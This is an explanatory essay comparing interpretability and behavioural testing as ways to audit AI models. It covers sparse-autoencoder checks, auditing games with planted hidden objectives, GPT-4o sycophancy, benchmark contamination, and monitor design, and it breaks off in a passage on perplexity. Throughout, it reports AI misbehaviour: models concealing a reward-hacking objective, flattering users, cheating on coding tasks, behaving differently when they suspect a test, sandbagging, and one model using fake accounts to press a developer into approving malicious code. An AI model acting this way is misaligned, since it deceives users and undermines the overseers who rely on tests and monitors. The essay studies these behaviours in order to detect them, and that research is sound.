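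Claims that an interpretation is an illusion need testing too. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that researchers could mislead themselves when they replaced a pattern of activity in a network with the pattern from another input and watched the output change. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. They attributed the illusions in its practical examples to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the method, but thought the criticism had helped the field.

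### Standards for an explanation

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos drew general lessons from such failures. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, measure results instead of just displaying them, and be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it felt. They also wanted researchers to test whether methods meant to help people did so. In one experiment they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict what a network would do, and in another they helped only slightly.

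A hypothesis about a neural network can be improved in stages. "Neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of a network's function" is too vague to test. "We should find such neurons" is testable, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter. A better hypothesis predicts that switching them off will make the network less accurate. The strongest version also predicts where the damage will be. Switching off neurons that respond to curves should hurt accuracy most on round objects, and the more selective the neuron, the greater the harm should be. This version also includes a rival prediction, that switching off a pattern spread over many neurons will do more damage than switching off single ones.

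Controlled experiments matter because some plausible hypotheses have failed. Morcos found that neurons that responded selectively to one class of image were no more important to a network's accuracy than neurons with confusing responses. He and Leavitt later trained networks to avoid this selectivity, and the networks did about as well or even better.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wanted interpretability to meet an engineer's standard. He thinks an interpretation is worth believing when someone can do something useful with it. If a neuron seems to detect dogs, that is a hypothesis, and running a few pictures through the network gives it only weak support. Casper judged that none of the four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at the 2021 NeurIPS conference had tested its method in a way an engineer would find convincing.

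Casper's remedy was to benchmark interpretability tools. In 2023 he and his colleagues planted 12 hidden triggers in an image-recognition network and gave people the output of nine tools meant to reveal them. Participants then tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, they were right less than half the time on average. An ordinary test set would not help with this task, because the triggers need not appear in it.

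Casper uses a benchmark to judge methods of inspecting networks. Someone can accept that standard and still reject the claim that benchmarks are enough for judging the networks themselves, because in Casper's benchmark somebody planted the flaw and knows the right answer.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later applied the same kind of check to sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about the same for interpretability as features from trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature from one could be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the network had learned.

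Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the activity patterns were random.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
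| Changing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial data with known true features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. This is strong evidence that good scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that a set of features is correct. It doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, because a better measure might distinguish them from the random ones.

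### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in March 2025 its interpretability team reported whether they were useful for the practical task of detecting when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe, which learns a weight for every activation at one layer of the model, with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

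A probe limited to a few meaningful features from the autoencoder might handle unfamiliar requests better than a probe with access to everything, because it has less opportunity to pick up accidental clues in its training data. The team tested this idea on Google's open model Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that trick a model into complying. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful sentence contained. The probes learned from 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

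The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit its training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, where the team had hoped it would do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, so the autoencoder seems to have lost relevant information.

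The autoencoder did help in one way. The team used its features to discover that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them probably made the ordinary probe look better, since it might otherwise have relied on them. The team thought that, with more time, it could have found the problem without the autoencoder.

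Other researchers had similar experiences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers, who had hoped the autoencoders would do better, write that promising early results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against.

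None of these results supports treating a network as a black box, because a linear probe reads activations too. But a probe provides little understanding of the network. An engineer can use one as an alarm without knowing why it works, and will then judge it by its test-set score, like any other classifier.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of DeepMind's results that a probe used only to classify inputs should count as an alternative to interpretability. He therefore thought the results should lower people's estimate of interpretability in general as well as of autoencoders, although he had never seen much reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. He also denied that the results were a test of whether autoencoders find the right concepts, since even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better detector.

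One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the autoencoder had missed the concept, or that the model had no single concept of harmful intent. Another participant thought the test was unfair because the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one people used to label the examples. A probe trained on those labels would learn the human concept, while an autoencoder might have correctly found the model's.

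Marks thinks interpretability is most promising when nobody can collect the data that a probe would need. For example, if a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies has learned to use gender as a clue, an engineer who can identify the gender features can remove them without a set of examples that separates gender from occupation. Marks and his colleagues did this, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. He still expects harder cases, such as distinguishing a model that gives its best estimate of the right answer from one that gives its prediction of what a person will accept. A commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Neither had an experiment that settled the disagreement.

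### Four teams and a hidden objective

Also in March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested inspection on a model that tried to conceal its objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective that its developers would not want, then asked teams who knew nothing about it to find out what was wrong with the model.

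Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements by scoring replies. The researchers used a language model to help write documents attributing 52 invented errors to reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. Claude also exploited the other five, and even new errors that it had only read about in a prompt, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this objective.

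| Team | What it could use | Result | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, sparse autoencoders, training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, sparse autoencoders, training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

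The key discovery was the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the collection, or about 450 of 4.5 million texts. Someone reading at random would have had to read about 10,000 texts to find one.

On Team 1, one researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with worrying behaviour and looked at which features became active. One feature was most active on the invented documents, which revealed the objective. Team 2 used a longer method that combined features with conversation.

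Team 3 had the weights but in practice used only the model's text. The team wrote the start of a reply for the model, phrased as a reminder to itself about what not to mention, and had the model finish the sentence hundreds of times. Some of the endings mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, so the team searched the training data for those terms. Just before that, they had found a document by searching for an invented person's name, an accident unlikely to help in a real audit.

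Team 4 noticed strange behaviour and sometimes came close to the cause, but never found it. The team identified fewer than 15% of the resulting behaviours. The organisers think conversation could have been enough in principle, since the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who knew to ask about it.

Team 1's speed may not have depended on interpretability. The organisers later put the same sentence into an ordinary search program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and an invented document came 20th. The program had no access to the model, so the sparse autoencoder may only have been acting as an expensive search engine. Marks and colleagues say this weakens the game as an example of interpretability's practical value.

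They then found cases where features did better than the search. When the researchers used a transcript in which Claude had put chocolate in a recipe, the search usually failed, but the features could still lead them to the documents. They could also find features without any example of odd behaviour. Out of a million features, 83 were active more than 90% of the time at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of those concerned the errors of reward models. This suggests that the autoencoder revealed something about the model as well as about the text. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these checks, and a team that didn't might not have thought to run them.

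The game gives the best evidence for the value of training data. All three teams that had it succeeded, including the one that treated the model as a black box, and the only team without it failed. But there were just four teams, and they differed in size and background. No team had access to the model's internals without the training data, so the game doesn't show how far a team could have got by inspecting only the internals.

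### Fifty-six models and an automatic investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made that missing comparison in a larger experiment. The researchers built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flattered the user, some were biased against AI regulation, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, one more effective than the other.

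Human teams can't play the same game twice, so the investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in each condition it had one additional tool. None of the tools gave it the training data. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if one was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

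With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools also left the network closed. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies:

- **Text completion**, in which the model continued a plain document instead of answering as a chatbot, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- **Writing the user's side** of a conversation raised it to 53.2%.
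- **Finishing a reply** that someone else had begun raised it to 51.6%.

Without the helper, these methods were no better than ordinary conversation.

Tools that used the model's internals helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, which adjusted the activations to make a model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time looking into those faults.

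This result seriously challenges the expectation that access to internals gives an auditor an automatic advantage, but it also depends on how well the investigator uses the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, features from the sparse autoencoder clearly pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The features helped more with a model biased against AI regulation, where the investigator succeeded once in 16 attempts with conversation alone and eight times with the autoencoder. It succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, but 15 times with each of two tools that needed no access to internals. Sheshadri and colleagues think such gaps may narrow as investigators become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is no longer close to the best models available.

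The best methods also had an advantage they might not have in a real audit. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its own faults will write more such documents. On models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool, whether for inspection or for more inventive questioning, improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

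### Planted and natural objectives

Researchers plant an objective so they can check whether an auditor has found it, but a planted objective may be easier to find than a natural one. Anthropic's game and half the AuditBench models relied on documents that stated the secret. Outside an experiment, a model might pick up an objective from many small influences, none of which mentions it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that brief, specialised training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tool that succeeds by detecting that change could fail on a model whose fault developed gradually.

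A planted objective may also be harder to find than an ordinary flaw. The researchers trained their models to resist questioning, while a flaw such as a tendency to flatter has no such protection and may be obvious to users. But a future model that deliberately hid its aims might hide them better than these models did. Despite its training, the model in Anthropic's game mentioned reward models, or the process that uses them, in 11% of its continuations of one carefully chosen opening.

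So success rates from these experiments are a poor estimate of how many real problems an audit would catch. They are more useful for comparing tools, but even the tools' ranking changed with the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind a dangerous future model will resemble.

### The pragmatic turn, and a reply to it

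After the results on harmful intent, the DeepMind team gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It went further in December 2025, when its leader, Neel Nanda, published two posts announcing a move to "pragmatic" interpretability. He explained the move in a talk the next day. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the team had spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well autoencoders reconstructed activations, and had learned little. He said it learned much more once it started asking what people could do with autoencoders.

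Nanda now recommends working backwards from a goal:

1. Choose something that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping a model from recognising that it is in a test.
2. Find a related task that researchers can measure on today's models.
3. Try the simplest method that might work, and use the result to decide whether to continue.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything true and useful. His favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting one pattern of activity made the model less likely to treat a situation as a test. Attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had contributed nothing to this result.

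This is a retreat from the most ambitious form of interpretability, but it doesn't support the view that test scores are enough. Nanda still wants researchers to use a model's internals and to investigate why it behaves as it does. Suppose a company catches a model putting a security flaw into the code that monitors it. To respond sensibly, the company needs to know whether the model is malicious or merely confused, and it can't learn that from how often the model does this.

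Nanda also still thinks sparse autoencoders are useful for some purposes. He says they do worse than simple methods when researchers know which concept they want to detect or change, but are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues use the same distinction in *Position*, a 2026 paper, to explain why autoencoders succeed in some cases and fail in others. The distinction fits most of the evidence, since the harmful-intent test began with a known concept and Team 1 began without one. But in AuditBench, which was a search for unknown behaviour, the autoencoders helped little overall.

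Some people still want full explanations. Cammarata, writing ten months after Nanda's posts, hopes that understanding will build on itself, as it does in a crossword. If he is right, a method may look useless on practical tasks for years and then improve quickly, in which case a two-week check would end the work too soon. The DeepMind team had itself conceded that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault in autoencoders from a fixable one. But this reply can excuse any number of failures unless its supporters say what progress they expect and by when.

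A better argument for completeness is that some people originally wanted sparse autoencoders to list everything a model represents, accurately enough to confirm that nothing dangerous was missing from the list. Simple probes can't replace such a list, because each one detects only what its maker chose to look for. The fact that probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful requests is therefore little evidence about whether anyone could produce the list. However, autoencoders' poor recovery of known features in artificial data suggests that today's versions are a long way from producing it.

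Marks, who defends interpretability, doubts that completeness is worth so much. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. That is reasonable for finding faults, since a partial explanation can show an investigator where to look, but less convincing for ruling them out. We could prove that the pixel-counting network was right on every image only because we knew all its weights. A single unknown weight could be large enough to change the answer.

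## Records from real use and pre-release testing

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what an auditor should find. A company about to release a model doesn't know which faults the model has, and a hospital using one may learn of a fault only when a patient is harmed. Records from pre-release testing and real use include faults that nobody planted, but they leave out any that went unnoticed.

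### The pneumonia study

Nobody looked inside a neural network to discover that a pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, though the story is often told that way. In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each fact about the patient. On another dataset they led by only about 0.02.

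A third kind of model, which learned rules people could read but was less accurate than the networks, revealed the asthma pattern. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who worked on the neural network, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma receive more aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care, and they may also notice trouble breathing and seek help sooner.

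The team reasoned that if the rule-learning program had found this pattern, the neural network must have found it too. They knew several ways to correct the network, such as removing asthma from the data or retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

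They were right to suspect other problems. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the old cases and tested it on another 4,352. The model has a graph for each of 46 facts about a patient, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk. It adds these contributions to those from ten pairs of facts, and the total is the logarithm of the odds of dying. An average patient's total is about −2.2, which means a 10% chance of death, and adding one point raises that chance to about 23%. The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The rules from the 1990s had not included either pattern.

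The readable model scored 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843, and Caruana says it matched the best of the old neural networks. So the hospitals would not have lost accuracy by using it. This fits Cynthia Rudin's claim that simple models can compete with deep networks on tables of medical data.

Better test data could hardly have exposed the fault. The pattern was real, and Caruana (2017) notes in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that it would be unethical to collect the data needed to contradict it.

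The team could have found the asthma problem without any new patients by changing "asthma" from no to yes in one patient's record and comparing the network's two predictions. Each record had only 46 facts, so they could have tested every one and shown the doctors each change that lowered the predicted risk. This is behavioural testing, since it uses only inputs and outputs. It produces no score, though, because a doctor has to judge whether each result makes sense for the hospital's decision about who should get care. The model was wrong only for that decision. Caruana points out that an insurer could use the same predictions as they stand, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive.

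The same method is much harder to apply to a photograph or a conversation, which has no short list of named facts to change one by one. The case also gives only limited support to mechanistic interpretability, because the team avoided the danger by replacing the network rather than by understanding it. No hospital used the network, so nobody knows how many patients it would have harmed, or how many its more accurate predictions would have saved.

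### A model that flattered its users

Potts mentions the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which people found and fixed without looking inside the model. It came from an update OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After the update, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

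OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update with benchmarks for mathematics, programming and conversation, a set of safety tests, and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of users who had the old one. The benchmark results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the staff said that the model felt slightly off, but none of them identified the problem as sycophancy, and the company had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the benchmark and A/B results and released the update.

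The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model during training for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users. The A/B test then counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the test could favour the same behaviour that the training had encouraged. Testing on a separate set of users doesn't solve this problem, because they also sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

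OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

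In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

This case supports behavioural testing in the broad sense, because people found the fault by observing the model and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old version. It supports benchmarks much less. The update passed them, and the people who noticed a problem were staff using their own judgement and then the public. It also helped that flattery is easy to notice and that OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home on a model's advice, some might die before anyone saw a pattern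 and restored the old version.

### Benchmarks that stop measuring what they should

A developer can write a test for a known fault, as OpenAI did for sycophancy, but tests become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects, scored automatically by running tests on the model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

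When the two faults combine, a higher score can be a bad sign. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 50 of 500 problems have a test that requires a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers would solve the other 450 and score about 90%. A model that scores 96% has passed at least 30 of the faulty tests, most likely because it saw the answers in training, so above 90% the benchmark mainly measures memorisation.

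A model can score well on a sound benchmark and still be unreliable. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of the 18 models they tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the same five averaged 86%.

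The size of the drop depends on whether a model fails the same questions each time. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 97% of questions right five times in a row if it always failed the same 3%. If it failed a random 3% on each attempt, that share would fall to 0.97^5, or about 86%. The fall in the real scores means that the models could answer many of these questions, but not reliably.

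This matters most when a model has to complete many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would complete a 100-step task without error only about 5% of the time. Giving the models longer to reason only partly helps, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did with text.

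Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. An engineer who wants to know whether a new version can do something at all needs to see its best performance, while someone deciding whether to rely on it needs to see its worst. The exam's questions started from past failures, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. But the exam is itself a benchmark, and it exposed this weakness through better questions and a stricter scoring rule, without anyone examining the models' activations.

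### Tests that a model recognises

Better test questions help less if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it may be in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model may state it in a reply or in its written reasoning, or it may be visible only in the model's activations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from a lack of evaluation invariance. A model has evaluation invariance if it behaves the same way whether or not the situation seems to be a test. Such a model is no problem for a tester, even if it recognises every test. Anthropic asks for this consistency in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave.

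The rule of three gives a worst-case estimate of how much evidence a tester loses when a model recognises tests. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But suppose the model recognises 96% of the tests and would behave well in all of those however it behaved elsewhere. Then only the other 400 tests provide evidence, and the limit rises to 3/400, or 0.75%, 25 times as high. More tests of the same kind add evidence only when the model fails to recognise them. Even those may not resemble real use, because they are not a random sample of the tests.

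Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nanda recounts that the model showed no misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, in the company's tests. It was also far better than earlier models at recognising tests. The result could therefore have come from a model that was well behaved in general, or from one that behaved well when it seemed to be undergoing a test.

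Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, and took the difference as a pattern that distinguished the two situations. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was working, the model seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could run more informative evaluations. They didn't need to know how the model recognised tests. But subtracting a pattern may also change things unrelated to testing, so a researcher who sees worse behaviour afterwards should check whether subtracting an arbitrary pattern of the same size has a similar effect.

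By late 2026 the problem had grown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

That figure is easy to misread, because a model could consider the possibility of a test every time without believing it or acting differently. Anthropic also measured something closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools went through transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus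 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema complains, Anthropic's report gives little idea of how the awareness affected the model's behaviour. In those 43% of transcripts, the awareness might have made the model behave much better or slightly better, or it might even have made it behave worse, if the model treated the consequences as unreal. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't work out how far to discount the good results.

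A behavioural experiment can sometimes measure the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

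Across all such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it still took shortcuts on a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, which nobody had designed as a trap. The average alone would have made it look as if Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. The experiment's result is tentative, because the work took a couple of days and the 34% and 7% come from one task chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. The experiment also measures how the model responds when told about a test, which may differ from how it responds when it suspects one itself.

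People who agree that a model has improved on safety tests can still disagree about why. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Repeating the test won't settle this, because both explanations predict the same good behaviour. Researchers have to change whether the model treats the situation as a test, examine its activations, or find records of how it behaves in real use.

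Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. In its 2026 Risk Report, covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company concedes that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, so evaluation awareness could distort measurements of a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic now bases some of them on transcripts of real work inside the company. It doesn't regard this as enough, and intends to keep other arguments for safety alongside its behavioural tests.

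### An outside opinion on the evidence

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of how that report dealt with misalignment. Anthropic had concluded in the report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

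A conclusion that a model is safe because its abilities are limited may be true, but it won't hold for long and has to be checked again whenever those abilities change. It also depends on measuring what models can do, which is what benchmarks do best. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, would undermine it. METR's review therefore supports using behavioural evidence to show that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, but gives much less support to using it to show that a capable model wouldn't.

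### Turning activations into text

Companies test AI models before release and also monitor them in use, typically by having one model read another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. AISI uses the term "monitorability" for how well such monitors can catch a system misbehaving, and reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

One cause is that models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and a monitor that reads only text will miss whatever they leave out. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful to monitors than that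 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers have responded with tools that turn activations themselves into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The first copy receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description in ordinary language.
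2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals.

The description replaces a sparse autoencoder's features, which somebody would still have to interpret. Any information about the activation has to pass through this description, so the first copy does better if it writes an informative one.

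This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two copies could in principle develop a code that looks like English but means something else, or the first copy could add plausible remarks that the second doesn't use. If a description includes the phrase "this looks like a test", and the second copy reproduces the activation equally well without it, the phrase may be an embellishment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. They checked their main examples with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

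The tool has been useful in practice. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. In an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. In Anthropic's earlier auditing game, the only team without training data had failed.

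Another tool, the Jacobian lens, is simpler. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one set changes when each number in another set changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables to estimate how activations in a middle layer affect what the model goes on to do, and lists the concepts those activations represent. For the prompt about Dallas, the list should ideally include "Texas", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

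Some positions in a text contribute mostly noise to that average. To address this, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) group similar activations, calculate a separate table for each group, and learn how much weight to give each group. In practice this mostly means discarding the groups that give poor results. They report that the new version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

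### What Anthropic gave up, and what it uses

Lindsey's update also announces a change of direction. For years the team mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they work together. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Turning activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. The team also investigates incidents, often to find out what a model was representing when it acted, or which part of the situation led to its decision.

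This is a substantial concession to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who doubted that anyone would produce a complete account at a reasonable cost. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, so two of the field's best-funded groups have now moved away from the most ambitious goal. Both now use what they can already read from their models without waiting for a full explanation, and neither has gone back to treating models as black boxes.

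Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitoring is a demanding use for any tool, because dangerous events are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In ten million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and miss ten. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. (These figures are invented, but the difficulty is general.)

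An imperfect monitor can still be valuable as a second check. If a monitor that reads the model's activations and one that reads its text each miss 10% of dangerous conversations, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100. The advantage disappears if they miss the same ones. An activation monitor is more likely than a second text monitor to make different mistakes from the first, which is a good reason to use it before it is reliable enough to work alone.

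Amodei had set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. In December 2026, the company's interpretability team didn't consider its tools reliable enough to use first. This uncertainty also affects Anthropic's 43% figure for evaluation awareness, which depends on interpretability tools and on a judge's reading of their output.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

If neither tests nor inspection can yet show that a very capable model is safe, companies could agree to limit how capable models become until safety can be shown. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each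 one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

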